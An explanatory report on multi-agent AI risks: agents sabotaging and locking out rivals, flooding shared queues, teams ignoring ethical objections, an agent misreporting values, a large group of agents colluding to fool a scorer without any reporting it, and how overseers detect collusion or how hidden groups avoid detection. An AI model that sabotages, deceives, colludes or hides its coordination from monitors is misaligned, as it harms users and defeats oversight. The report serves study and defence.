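Coordination failures can cause harm on their own, because agents with harmless instructions can damage each other's work and the systems they share. In Anthropic's experiments, agents with an ordinary programming job sabotaged each other, and agents that were only trying to submit their jobs flooded a shared queue. Coordination failures can also hinder groups of agents that intend harm.

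### Three agents and one program

In each run of an Anthropic experiment, three copies of one model worked on the same server. Each had four hours to convert the same Python program to a different language, such as Rust, Go or TypeScript, and nobody told the agents about each other. The researchers ran the experiment 120 times with each model and based it on behaviour they had seen in real use.

Each agent soon found that something was undoing its work. With every model tested, the agents quickly assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They fought back by disabling each other's accounts, running programs that repeatedly shut down the others' versions, and disguising their own code as someone else's. One Opus 4.6 agent planned to make its Rust version identify itself as TypeScript so that a rival's program would leave it alone.

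Each run had one of four outcomes: one agent won by force, usually by locking the others out; all but one agent gave up (passivity); all the agents agreed to a settlement (a truce); or the run was still unresolved after four hours. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never resolved, with dozens in the second group. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models were resolved within two hours. With Mythos 5, about 118 of the 120 runs (98%) ended in a truce.

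Stronger models didn't always behave better along the way. Agents running Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 often locked the other agents out before making peace. Anthropic attributes this to more capable models being able to take forceful action more quickly. To lock others out, an agent must first work out who is undoing its changes and how to stop them, and a stronger model does both sooner. Making peace requires a different ability, realising that the others may just be following their own instructions. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 repeatedly failed to realise this and kept escalating.

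The 98% figure leaves out any damage the agents did before their truce, and even a ten-minute lockout could take a real service offline. Some of the truces were also bad for users. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which language produced the fastest program, and the losers gave up on what their users had asked for. In one run, the Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. In many of the other peaceful runs, the agents cleaned up their malicious code, explained the conflict and asked for a human, which is probably what most operators would want.

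Even with perfect coordination, the agents could not have satisfied all three users, but they could have avoided nearly all of the damage by asking who else was working on the program. The operators could also have prevented the worst damage by not giving the agents power over each other's accounts.

### How a queue floods

In another experiment, Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues for a system with limited capacity. The agents had no other way to coordinate, and they soon set up programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, or one for about every 20,500 requests.

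Each step towards such a flood can be sensible for the agent that takes it. Suppose ten agents each ask once a second, and every free slot goes to whoever asks next:

1. Each agent sends a tenth of the requests and gets a tenth of the slots.
2. One agent starts asking 30 times a second. It now sends 30 of every 39 requests, so it gets about 77% of the slots.
3. The other nine get less than 3% each, and the obvious remedy is to ask more often too.
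4. Once all ten ask 30 times a second, each is back to a tenth of the slots, but the system has to handle 300 requests a second instead of 10.
5. An agent that went back to asking once a second would get 0.4% of the slots, so none of them has a reason to slow down alone.

At this rate, ten agents would send 2.4 million requests in just over two hours. The flood does further harm if the system uses capacity to reject requests. Anthropic's figures don't show how many jobs the system would have accepted from agents that waited longer between requests, so we can't tell how much work the flood prevented.

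Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, studied a similar problem with simpler rules. Five agents shared a server with 20 units of computing power per round, and each could request between 2 and 8 units. If the requests added up to a total S of more than 20, an agent that had requested x units received only

x × (20 / S)²

If all five agents request 8 units, each gets 8 × (20/40)² = 2 instead of the 4 it could have had, and half of the server's capacity is wasted. But if one agent requests 8 while the others request 4, it gets 8 × (20/24)² ≈ 5.6 and the others get 2.8 each. Under these rules, an agent gets more in that round by requesting more, whatever the others do.

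Agents told to put their own work first overloaded the server, as the incentives would suggest. Agents told to make avoiding an overload their first priority did better but still overloaded it, even though they saw the results of each round. Their failure is harder to blank on selfishness, because they shared this goal and could have met it with five requests for 4 units each. Each version ran for only five rounds, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

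Agents can also overuse a resource when restraint would serve their own interests. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), four agents managed electricity for users who had a surplus by day and needed power at night. Each agent had to keep its own supply running and could draw on a shared reserve. They drew too much from the reserve, although they could have preserved it and still met their longer-term goals.

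A shared forum where agents agree on rules might help, but Anthropic cautions that this depends on the agents' instructions and on how inclined the model is to collaborate. Limiting how often each agent may make requests would work without any agreement between them.

### When many agents make the same mistake

A correlated failure occurs when many agents make the same mistake at once because they share a model or a situation. Copies of one model are especially prone to this because they tend to make the same choices. In one case, 18 agents picked the same branch name. When Anthropic asked agents to write short stories on any subject, several of them, across separate runs, titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

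Similarity can protect the target of an attack, because copies of a model may all fail to find the same weakness. But it makes the worst days much worse for a system the agents share. Suppose 100 agents each have a 1% chance of making a damaging mistake on any given day, and the system can cope with ten mistakes at once. If the mistakes are independent, they will average one a day, and more than ten will happen on the same day less than once in ten million days. If all the agents always make the same choice, the average is still one mistake a day, but all 100 agents fail together on one day in 100 and overwhelm the system, with no mistakes on the other 99. Testing a single agent would show the same 1% daily chance of a mistake in both cases.

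Using different models helps less than it would if their mistakes were independent. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84% of questions, although at least one model had the right answer on 98%. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and made independent mistakes, a majority vote would be right more than 99% of the time.

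Researchers disagree about which models are most alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, and also between models that were individually accurate. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough numerical estimates and found no clear difference between models of the same family and other pairs. But their average errors on each question were correlated at around 0.65 across all pairs. If n estimates have equally large errors with a correlation of r, averaging them multiplies the typical error by

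√(r + (1 − r)/n)

With r = 0.65 and n = 15, this is 0.82, so averaging removes only 18% of the error. It would remove 74% if the errors were independent.

The same problem weakens safeguards that use one model to check another. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) notes that layers of defence are reliable only if they fail under different conditions. A reviewing model that shares the misconceptions of the model it checks will approve the mistakes they cause.

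Making agents more varied doesn't fully solve the problem either. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) builds on a classic puzzle about a bar that is worth visiting only if it isn't too full. If everyone predicts the crowd using the same reasoning, they will all go or all stay home. More varied agents should spread out better, but *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) found that when a resource was scarce, a mix of different models overloaded it more often, while agents that formed "tribes" overloaded it less. Mixing models can guard against a shared mistake, but it doesn't relieve the shortage.

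### Teams that lose their scruples

A team of well-behaved agents can act less ethically than a single agent, even though its members can check each other. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found this with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. They compared a single agent with organisations of agents that had different roles, using 12 tasks in which the most profitable answer was unethical or harmful.

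In ten of the tasks, the agents wrote a business plan for a client. The researchers based these tasks on real cases in which US regulators had taken action against a company. In one, the client was a regional bank that wanted higher profits, a goal the lender Countrywide had pursued through discriminatory lending. In the other two tasks, the agents wrote software. One program recommended news articles, and false stories attracted more views. The other decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis on a limited budget.

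The organisations achieved more for the business than single agents did but scored lower on ethics, which the researchers measured mainly against Anthropic's published principles for Claude. Human raters who did not know which system had written a plan gave single agents an average ethics score of 0.72 out of 1, and organisations 0.38. Single agents refused to write a plan more often, but this explained only about 22% of the gap in the automated ethics scores.

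The agents' working records suggest two causes. Managers divided the job into narrow parts, and an agent that only had to produce financial projections rarely thought about who the plan might hurt. Some agents with broader roles objected, but the others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. In the software teams, reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the work. One reviewer approved a strategy that maximised misinformation, although it had designed a more balanced one itself.

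In these cases, poor coordination did not limit the harm. The agents still wrote the plans, but the objections that might have stopped them got lost. However, part of the gap may exist simply because the software tasks set profit directly against ethics. A team that is better at pursuing profit will then score worse on ethics even if no agent ignores an objection.

Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with the newer Opus 4.5. The table shows how much lower the organisations scored on ethics than single agents, on a scale from 0 to 1.

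| Task | Gap with Opus 4.1 | Gap with Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Business plans | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| News recommendations | 0.14 | 0.14 |

The gap nearly disappeared on two kinds of task and stayed the same on the third. Sonnet 4 showed a large gap similar to Opus 4.1's, but two OpenAI models showed no consistent gap. The organisation's structure made little difference across 90 versions with 3 to 16 agents. Some models therefore show the effect, and better models can remove much of it, but a developer can't assume that a model that behaves well alone will behave well in a team.

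Huang and colleagues looked for a wider range of group failures, 15 risks in all. Several of their results also show agents becoming less careful in a team. GPT-4o asked for clarification of an ambiguous request when it worked alone, but never when it was the first agent in a chain. For example, it booked a trip to Springfield without checking which of several Springfields the user meant. In a medical test, one agent played a senior doctor who recommended the wrong treatment. The final plan was correct in all ten runs when the later agents knew nothing special about the doctor, but wrong in all ten when they were told that the doctor was very experienced, even with a warning that experts can be mistaken.

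Other experiments in the study produced something closer to misconduct. In one, three agents competed for cheap computing time, each trying to save money for itself. Two of them moved each other up the queue, and the third could not afford to finish its job. The two coordinated rather well, and that is what harmed the third. In another test, an agent that passed a map to its partner gave false values for some of the targets in all eight runs, and for 56% of them on average, even though its instructions put the team's score first and its own second. Most of the experiments used older models and only a few runs per condition, so they are better evidence that these failures can happen than of how often they do.

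### Cases outside the laboratory

The clearest real case involves people using similar AI tools. In May 2026, Linus Torvalds, who leads development of the Linux operating system's core, complained that duplicate bug reports had overwhelmed its private security mailing list. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing list almost entirely unmanageable* explains that researchers were running the same tools on the same code and finding the same bugs. They could not see each other's reports because the list was private. Maintainers spent their time sorting duplicates and pointing people to fixes that were weeks old. Each report may have been reasonable to send, like each request to the flooded queue.

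The code-sharing site GitHub had an outage of nearly eight hours on August 17, 2026. GitHub's *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* (2026) attributes it to a component that could not keep up with record traffic. During the recovery, software on users' machines repeatedly retried failed requests, which added to the load. GitHub is now limiting how often its own services retry requests to each other, to keep similar surges from spreading between them.

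It is less certain that AI agents caused the outage. Monthly commits (saved changes to code) had risen from 1.4 to 2.9 billion since April, but GitHub's account doesn't attribute the outage to agents. Neowin's *GitHub pivots to 'Availability First' as AI agent surge triggers reliability crisis* links the longer-term growth to agents. It reports that GitHub began planning for ten times its capacity in October 2025 and had raised the target to thirty times by February.

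In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues ran six agents with their own email accounts and a shared chat service, and had 20 researchers interact with them for two weeks. This setup was closer to everyday use than most experiments. The agents used up resources without limit, made services unavailable and passed unsafe practices on to each other. But many of the researchers were trying to make them fail, so the results don't show how often such failures would happen by accident. Some of the failures also needed only one agent, such as one that kept answering the same emails because nobody had told it when to stop.

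More serious cases may follow as companies let agents run live systems. Hochstein (2026) compares putting agents in charge of fixing outages to automating a control system, except that the agents are themselves extremely complex software (*Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*). For instance, an agent trying to restart a failing service could clash with another trying to shut it down, even though both are doing their jobs.

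### How do these harms compare with deliberate ones?

Most accidental clashes are easier to notice and stop than a deliberate attack. When agents flood a queue or fight over a server, something soon breaks and its owner has a reason to investigate. The agents in the conversion experiment hid from each other, but many eventually told people what had happened. A new limit is also more likely to stop an accidental flood, because there is no attacker who might look for a way around it.

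The lost objections are an exception. A finished business plan looks the same whether no agent saw a problem or one agent saw it and the others stopped writing to that agent. The team's owner might see only that the plan was good for business.

Accidental harms are also harder to prevent by making each agent safe. A developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests, but a request to convert a program to Rust isn't harmful. The number of possible clashes grows faster than the number of agents. Suppose all the agents work on the same system and one pair in 10,000 has conflicting instructions. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and the chance of at least one conflict is about 0.4%. With 100 agents, there are 4,950 pairs and the chance is 39%. With 1,000 agents, we should expect about 50 conflicts. Agents that share nothing can't clash, so keeping agents on separate systems would cut these numbers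 sharply.

Coordination failures are simplest to prevent when one organisation runs all the agents, since it can assign the work and set the limits. Reid and colleagues warn that when agents from different organisations interact, failures can arise that no single organisation's controls can address. If three companies' agents together flood a fourth company's service, each of the three may see only its own agent making a reasonable number of requests.

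## Do secret groups become easier to find as they grow?

A secret group usually becomes easier to find as it grows, because more members could reveal it and there are more messages to notice. But how the members communicate and how quickly they finish can matter more than how many there are. Most of the evidence comes from human groups that were eventually caught, and AI agents may lack some of the reasons people have for revealing secrets.

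### More members and more messages

Suppose each member has a 1% chance of exposing the group in a given month, by confessing, boasting or making a mistake. If these chances are independent, the chance that at least one of n members exposes the group is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

That is 4.9% for 5 members and 39.5% for 50.

Communication adds another risk of detection. Suppose an outsider has a 0.1% chance each month of noticing each link between two members. By Brooks's count of pairs, a group of 50 has 1,225 links if all members talk to each other, but only 49 if they talk only to one central member.

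| How 50 members communicate | Links | Risk from links | Risk from links and members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone talks to everyone | 1,225 | 71% | 82% |
| Ten cells of five, with leaders in a chain | 109 | 10% | 46% |
| Everyone talks only to a central hub | 49 | 5% | 42% |

Fifty people connected only through a hub run about the same risk of being found through their links as ten people who all talk to each other. But no structure removes the 39.5% risk from the members themselves. Anyone who catches the central member can also learn about all the others, who then have no way to reach each other. An ordinary member of a five-person cell, by contrast, can name only four people.

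In *How to organize crime*, Baccara and Bar-Isaac (2008) model this choice mathematically. Sharing information makes a criminal group more efficient, partly by building trust, but leaves it more vulnerable to the police. In their model, both hierarchies and separate cells can be sensible compromises.

The hub looks safest partly because the table counts links rather than messages. If each message carries the 0.1% chance of detection, 100 messages sent directly between members carry a 9.5% risk. Sending them through a hub takes 200 messages and raises the risk to 18%. When risk depends on the number of messages, a hub helps only if it reduces how much the members communicate.

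The risk of a leak also depends on how quickly the group finishes. If a group grows from five members to 50 and finishes in one month instead of ten, its risk stays at 39.5%, because the work still takes 50 member-months. But if poor coordination means the larger group takes 2.5 months, the total rises to 125 member-months and the risk to 72%. Coordination failures can therefore expose a group by keeping its members at work for longer, even if the failures themselves leave no trace.

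### How long do conspiracies stay secret?

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to measure how often people leak. For a group of N people, the chance of exposure within t years is

L(t) = 1 − exp(−t × (1 − (1 − p)ᴺ))

Here p is each member's chance of leaking in a year, and 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ is the chance that at least one of the N members does. The exponential adds up this risk over time.

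He estimated p from three secrets that came out, assuming that each had reached at least a 50% chance of exposure by the time it did. The first was the US National Security Agency's (NSA) internet surveillance, which Edward Snowden revealed. The second was the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials withheld penicillin from African-American men with syphilis. The third was the FBI's use of unsound forensic tests.

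| Secret | People involved, at most | Years until exposure | Leaks per million people per year, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA surveillance | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 245 |

At the lowest of these rates, a group could have about 2,500 members and still keep its risk of exposure over five years below 5%. The limit falls to 1,257 over ten years and 125 over a century. At the FBI rate, the five-year limit is about 42 people.

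Critics have found many problems with these estimates. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, objects that three cases are too few and that the headcounts are guesses. The 30,000 people in the NSA case are the agency's entire staff. If only 300 of them knew about the surveillance, the leak rate would be a hundred times higher. Grimes chose large headcounts so that his rates would be minimums, but a minimum that could be a hundred times too low is of little use for predicting how long a particular group will last.

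The formula also gives odd results for very large groups. Because its yearly risk can't exceed 1, even a conspiracy of everyone on Earth would take three years to reach a 95% chance of exposure. In *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, Grimes (2021) used weeks instead of years and found that a plot involving 886,640 drug-company employees would reach 95% in 45 weeks. Using years would give about 3.1 years for the same group. The unit makes little difference for groups of up to a few thousand. In *Correction* (2016), he fixed a separate error that affected groups that change in size.

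A leak also has to reach someone who acts on it. At the FBI, Frederic Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors between 1992 and 1997, but the scandal did not become public until 1998. People raised ethical questions about the Tuskegee study years before Peter Buxtun exposed it in 1972. OpenAI's staff likewise did not stop the test after the June 27 alert.

### What secrecy costs

Hiding can force a group to organise itself in ways that make its work harder. In the 1950s, American makers of heavy electrical equipment, including General Electric and Westinghouse, secretly fixed prices. Baker and Faulkner (1993) reconstructed three of the price-fixing networks, those for switchgear, transformers and turbines. OpenScienceASAP's *Review of “The Social Organization of Conspiracy”* summarises their findings.

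Theories of how lawful businesses organise suggest that routine work suits a hierarchy, while people doing complex work need more freedom to decide things among themselves. The conspiracies followed the opposite pattern, and the one involving turbines, which had the most complex information to handle, was the most centralised.

Members of the decentralised conspiracies were more likely to be found guilty, as were people who were deeply involved in a conspiracy. In the turbine conspiracy, top executives were at particular risk. This fits the idea that a hub protects the people around it better than the people at its centre. But the study measured convictions, not discovery, since investigators found all three networks. Only the turbine conspiracy was highly centralised, so something else about it could also explain the difference.

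Morselli and colleagues (2007) described a trade-off between efficiency and security in secret groups. They expected drug traffickers, who want quick profits, to favour efficiency, and terrorists, who can prepare for longer, to favour security. Manzi and Calderoni (2026) write in *A simulation approach to assess law enforcement intervention impact* that studies of real networks don't consistently support this divide.

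Manzi and Calderoni simulated different kinds of drug gang over five years, using details from a police investigation in Naples. Their "efficient" gangs traded more and coordinated closely, while their "secure" gangs recruited cautiously and compartmentalized information. In one experiment, police raided every gang once, after two years, and arrested the same share of members in each.

| Share of members arrested | Secure gangs surviving | Efficient gangs surviving |
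|---|---|---|
| No major raid | Under 50% | About 85% |
| 10% | 16.5% | 49.1% |
| 20% | 15.2% | 36.0% |
| 40% | 14.9% | 19.2% |
| 60% | 12.4% | 10.4% |

Secure gangs earned less because of their caution and often ran out of money. They did better than efficient gangs only when police arrested 60% of the members. In a second experiment, efficient gangs faced earlier, larger and more frequent raids than secure ones. Secure gangs then survived more often at every level of arrests except the lowest.

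The researchers assumed in their model that efficient gangs are more exposed, so the simulation can't show whether such gangs really are easier to find. If they are, the simulation suggests that a group gains by coordinating openly when it expects little attention from the police, but may do better to accept slower work when it expects a lot.

### The groups nobody found

Researchers can study only the secret groups that have been discovered. *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail* quotes the philosopher David Coady, who sees no reason to believe that conspiracies usually come to light. Grimes accepts that using exposed cases may make his leak rates too high, but thinks his high estimates of how many people were involved more than offset this. Nobody can check this without knowing about the groups that stayed hidden.

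The bias can be large. Suppose half of all secret groups are careless, with a 20% chance of exposure each year, and the other half are careful, with a 1% chance. After five years, 67% of the careless groups have been exposed, but only 5% of the careful ones. The average yearly chance of exposure is about 19% among the exposed groups, compared with 10.5% among all groups. A researcher who saw only the exposed groups would learn almost nothing about the careful ones.

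For the same reason, it is hard to say what share of cartels the authorities catch. Economists can estimate a yearly detection rate from how long the caught cartels lasted. But that rate applies only to cartels like the ones caught, and nobody has a list of those that escaped detection.

Records of a group's size can also be misleading. Once investigators find one member, they look for that person's contacts, so the recorded size depends partly on how hard they looked. They may also never investigate a small group that does little damage. Both effects would make large groups look easier to find than they are.

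### Would AI agents give each other away?

The figure of 39.5% for 50 members assumes that they leak independently, but copies of one model may share a disposition to report or stay silent. Suppose that one model in a hundred would report its group and the other 99 never would. The average chance of reporting is still 1%, but a group of 50 copies of one randomly chosen model also has only a 1% chance of being exposed, and adding more copies doesn't raise it. On the other hand, if a developer trains a model to report reliably, any copy of it could expose a group.

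None of the roughly 1,200 agents on OpenAI's board in July alerted a person. If each agent independently had a 1% chance of doing so, the chance that all of them would stay silent was about six in a million. Either each agent's chance of reporting was much lower than 1%, or their choices were closely linked.

People might also have stayed silent, because the attack ended so quickly. Even at the FBI leak rate, a group of 1,200 people would have had less than a 0.5% chance of a leak in six days. Human whistleblowers often act after months or years of doubt, and they have friends, lawyers and journalists to turn to. An agent whose run ends when it submits an answer has little opportunity to develop doubts or turn to anyone.

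Some agents report problems, as Claude Opus 5.5 did with the faulty test in Vaid's experiments. But reporting a faulty test is easier than informing on a group the agent has joined, and no published experiment seems to have measured how often agents do that.

AI agents are much easier to record than people. Human conspirators can meet in private and write nothing down, while agents usually communicate through systems that their operator controls, and many write out their reasoning before they act. Suppose a monitor reads a random 1% of messages and recognises half of the incriminating ones it reads. Each incriminating message then has a 0.5% chance of exposing the group. The July agents posted 1,188 messages in their first three hours. If half of these had been incriminating, this monitor would have had a 95% chance of catching the group in that time. Real monitors may recognise a larger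 or smaller share of incriminating messages.

With a shared board, the number of links also grows only in proportion to the number of agents. The 1,200 agents could form 719,400 pairs, but each agent needed only one link to the board. Anyone who found the board could read what all the agents had posted. But a board is much easier to replace than a human ringleader, and agents soon built another after OpenAI erased the old one.

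Agents may also be able to hide their messages. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes research in which language models concealed secrets in ordinary-looking text. Agents that coordinate tacitly don't need messages, so their group can grow without creating links for a monitor to find.

### Leniency, whistleblowers and audits

Authorities encourage leaks from human cartels through leniency programmes. The first member to confess escapes punishment, so each has a reason to confess before the others do. In 2016, the European Commission fined a group of truck makers €2.93 billion, but the manufacturer MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion because it had revealed the cartel.

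Idowu and colleagues propose a similar rule for AI agents. They have not tested it, but a simple example shows how it could work. Suppose two colluding agents each gain 10 points if both stay silent. If only one reports, it gets 0 and the other loses 20. If both report, each has an even chance of being first, so each loses 10 on average. Let q be the chance that the other agent reports. The expected results are then

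silence: 10 − 30q

reporting: −10q

An agent should therefore report if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do so.

Copies of one model might see the choice differently. An agent that expects its copy to do whatever it does would compare a gain of 10 points from joint silence with a loss of 10 from joint reporting, and stay silent. A reward of just over 10 points for the first to report would persuade independent agents, but copies would need more than 40. With a reward that large, two agents could profit by colluding so that one could report it. Idowu and colleagues warn that agents could take turns to collude and report. However, copies don't always reason this way. In Anthropic's prisoner's dilemma, they both defected.

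Leniency also works only if the agents want to avoid the punishment. In July, some agents volunteered for experiments that could end their own runs, so a threat to shut them down might not have persuaded them to confess. Models are also hard to punish, because a developer can change a model slightly and release it under a new name.

Penalties can work on learning programs when the offence is easy to measure. In a simulation by Idowu and colleagues, pricing programs learned to collude. When the researchers penalised them for charging more than the market average, collusion fell steeply and almost disappeared at high penalties. An operator must know what to penalise, though, which is harder with a group that might be planning almost anything.

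Another proposal is to reward separate whistleblower agents, which take no part in the work, for finding collusion. This avoids relying on colluders to report the group, but the whistleblowers might make false reports to collect the reward. Idowu and colleagues worry that such reports would be hard to verify because an AI agent can't always offer the kind of evidence a human witness can. That seems right for tacit collusion, where an agent may not know it is taking part. Verification is easier when agents talk openly, because an operator with complete records can look up the messages.

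Auditors may gain the most from the switch to AI, because they can rerun a group of agents with its communication channel removed. They can't do this with a human cartel. If the agents still act alike without the channel, shared training may explain the similarity. If they stop acting alike, the channel probably mattered. Idowu and colleagues suggest combining such tests with random audits, so that agents can't behave well only when they expect a check.

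Operators can also make collusion harder to sustain. Idowu and colleagues cite Keppo and colleagues (2025), who found that language-model agents colluded less when there were more of them and when their algorithms were more varied. Growth can therefore weaken a secret group before anyone finds it. But a member of a price-fixing group can profit by undercutting the others. The July agents were all trying to fool the same scorer, so they had no such reason to betray each other as their group grew.

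## Can overseers spot coordination among AI agents?

Overseers can spot some coordination among AI agents, but not yet reliably enough to find a rare illicit group among many innocent ones. In a test published in November 2026, language models that read agents' discussions caught at most a quarter of collusion attempts while wrongly flagging one innocent group in a hundred. If one group in a thousand were colluding, about 98% of flagged groups would be innocent.

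An overseer can look for three signals, and each needs different records.

| Signal | Example from the July 2026 incident | What the overseer has to record |
|---|---|---|
| Messages between agents | Requests for help on the board | Every message, including notes left in files and shared systems, with its sender, readers and time |
| Similar or simultaneous actions | Hundreds of agents turning to Hugging Face within a day | What each agent did and when, and how alike innocent agents are in the same situation |
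| Errors from poor coordination | An agent changing another's files despite a request to wait | Failed and repeated actions, changes to shared files, and what each agent was supposed to be doing |

### Reading what agents write

In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) simulated committees of three to eight agents, all running the small open-weight model Qwen3-14B. The agents discussed a case for four rounds and then voted between two options, one of which the evidence favoured. In 1,000 runs, the researchers secretly told some agents to steer the committee towards the other option, and gave them a private channel if there were two or more. The 1,900 runs without collusion included agents that coordinated privately for honest reasons, and agents that were told to collude but refused.

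The detectors had to decide before the vote. Some read only the public discussion. Others were probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity as it writes.

| Detector | Attempts caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B reading the discussion | 10% |
| Mistral-Small-24B reading the discussion | 25% |
| Word-count classifier trained on examples | 20% |
| Probe from earlier research | 7% |
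| Probe trained with harder innocent cases | 86% |
| Probe trained on agents that chose freely whether to collude | 45% |

The text readers did badly partly because in 57% of the attempts, no colluder argued for the target option in public before the vote. Even a detector given every agent's public position in every round caught only 5% of attempts, so the better text readers presumably used clues in the wording.

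The same detectors look much better when scored after the vote. Researchers often measure a detector by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random guilty case above a random innocent one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The two language models scored 0.97 after the vote and 0.67 before it. A rule that only checked whether anyone had voted for the target scored 0.99 after the vote, but it can't give a warning before the decision, which is when an overseer usually wants one.

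The 86% is less impressive than it looks, because the probe had mostly learned to detect the order to collude. When Mohsin and Rahman removed that order from the text the model was processing and left the agents' own words, the probe's AUROC for telling colluders from refusers fell from 1.00 to 0.61. The probe also flagged 59% of the runs in which agents received the order but never acted on it. This makes it little use against agents like those of July, which nobody had told to collude.

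The 45% is a better guide to what a probe can learn about an agent's decision, because that probe was trained on agents that had the same instructions and differed only in their choices. In a further test, the researchers trained the collusive goal into some agents and gave them no order. Probes separated these agents from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.995, although the probes may have detected some other trace of the training.

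Agents that collude without being told to can also leave little evidence of it in their messages. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, which introduced the earlier probe, tested its methods in settings where agents had begun to collude without instructions. In one setting, the agents stated their coordination in only 2 of 229 collusive runs. Probes trained on instructed collusion transferred only partly to these settings.

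### Comparing words with actions

An auditor can also check whether some agents do better than they should at the others' expense. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Colosseum*, audited teams running 19 models on cooperative jobs such as sharing out software tickets or scheduling meetings. For each agent, they calculated its regret, which is the reward it could have earned given everyone else's choices, minus the reward it did earn. Then, for a pair of agents that might be colluding,

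advantage = average regret of the other agents − average regret of the pair

If the others each lost 30 points and the pair lost 10 each, the pair's advantage is 20.

The researchers gave two agents a private channel but no reason to collude. With 11 of the 19 models tested (58%), the pair had a larger advantage than in teams with only a public channel. A language model that read the conversations detected clearly more collusion with only two of the 19 (11%). When the researchers told the pair to maximise its own joint reward, both the pair's advantage and the detected collusion rose with 15 of the 19 models.

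The first result suggests that an auditor who only reads messages will miss a lot, but it is weak evidence of collusion. If the private channel made no difference, each model would have a roughly even chance of scoring above zero, and there would be about a one-in-three chance that 11 or more of the 19 did. In one of the private messages, an agent said which task it was taking and suggested that the two avoid duplicating work. That is good teamwork, which might help any two agents with an extra channel. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of secrecy from that of having more room to communicate.

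Messages can also make collusion look worse than it is. Some agents planned in their conversations to collude but then chose innocent actions, which the researchers call "collusion on paper". An auditor who compares words with actions can catch both kinds of error, but needs to know what the team was supposed to achieve, what each agent earned and which agents might be working together. The first two are hard to define for most real jobs, and the third is what the auditor is trying to find out.

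Overseers can sometimes spot coordination just by comparing an agent's behavior with its own past behavior. In a bluffing game in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026), players could challenge each other's claims. Colluders challenged 97.6% of the time without a secret communication tool and 30.7% of the time with it. An overseer with a record of earlier games could see this change without reading any messages.

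### Matching prices without an agreement

Some groups of AI agents coordinate without sending each other messages. In Anthropic's pricing game, three to eight sellers each paid a wholesale price of 10. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the researchers removed every direct channel, the sellers still matched prices to the penny through the public listings board.

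A simple example shows how a board can be enough. Suppose three sellers all charge 15, and 90 customers buy from whoever is cheapest:

1. Each seller serves 30 customers and earns 5 on each, or 150 per round.
2. A seller that cuts its price to 14.99 wins all 90 customers and earns about 449 in that round.
3. The others see the cut on the board and respond. If a price war drives the price down to 10, nobody earns anything afterwards.
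4. A seller that had left its price alone would have earned 450 after three rounds, slightly more than the cut brought in.

A seller that expects a long price war therefore has a reason to keep its price at 15, and so do its rivals. Customers pay the same inflated price as they would under a secret agreement, but the sellers don't need an agreement, so an overseer looking for one won't find it.

Identical prices don't prove collusion either, because sellers that compete as hard as they can will also end up with matching prices, just above 10. The price level and what happens after someone cuts the price are more informative than the match.

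The problem is worse when the agents are copies of one model. Two copies with the same costs and the same view of the board are likely to reason their way to the same price. In Anthropic's game-building project, 18 of 30 agents chose the same branch name, so two agents picked at random would have matched at least 35% of the time. If a secret agreement always produces a match, and unrelated people otherwise match 1% of the time, a match between two people is 100 times as likely with an agreement as without one. Between these copies, a match is less than three times as likely with an agreement, so it is only weak evidence that they agreed on anything.

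Rerunning the agents without their private channel can expose ordinary collusion, but that test is inconclusive here because they coordinated through the board. An auditor could change one listed price and see whether the others follow, but honest competitors also respond to each other's prices. When coordination is tacit, limiting the outcome, such as how far prices can rise above cost, may be more practical than looking for proof of an agreement.

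Overseers can use the similarity of copies to detect collusion. Honest copies with the same role should be interchangeable, so a pair will stand out if their internal activity shares something that the other agents lack. *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (2026) describes a detector that works this way and needs no labelled examples of collusion. On committee tasks, it achieved 85% of the above-chance performance of probes trained on labelled examples, so if a trained probe had an AUROC of 0.90, this detector would score about 0.84. It can show how a group divides but not which side is colluding, and it doesn't apply to teams whose members have different jobs.

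### Coordinated accounts on social media

Social media researchers have the most experience of finding groups by their similar behaviour. They usually look for accounts that are too alike to be independent, but Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) argue in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that AI will undermine this approach. They describe swarms of AI-run accounts with lasting identities that pursue a shared goal while varying what they write and when. Such accounts would look less alike than older bots. Sudden bursts of similar posts can also come from real grassroots campaigns.

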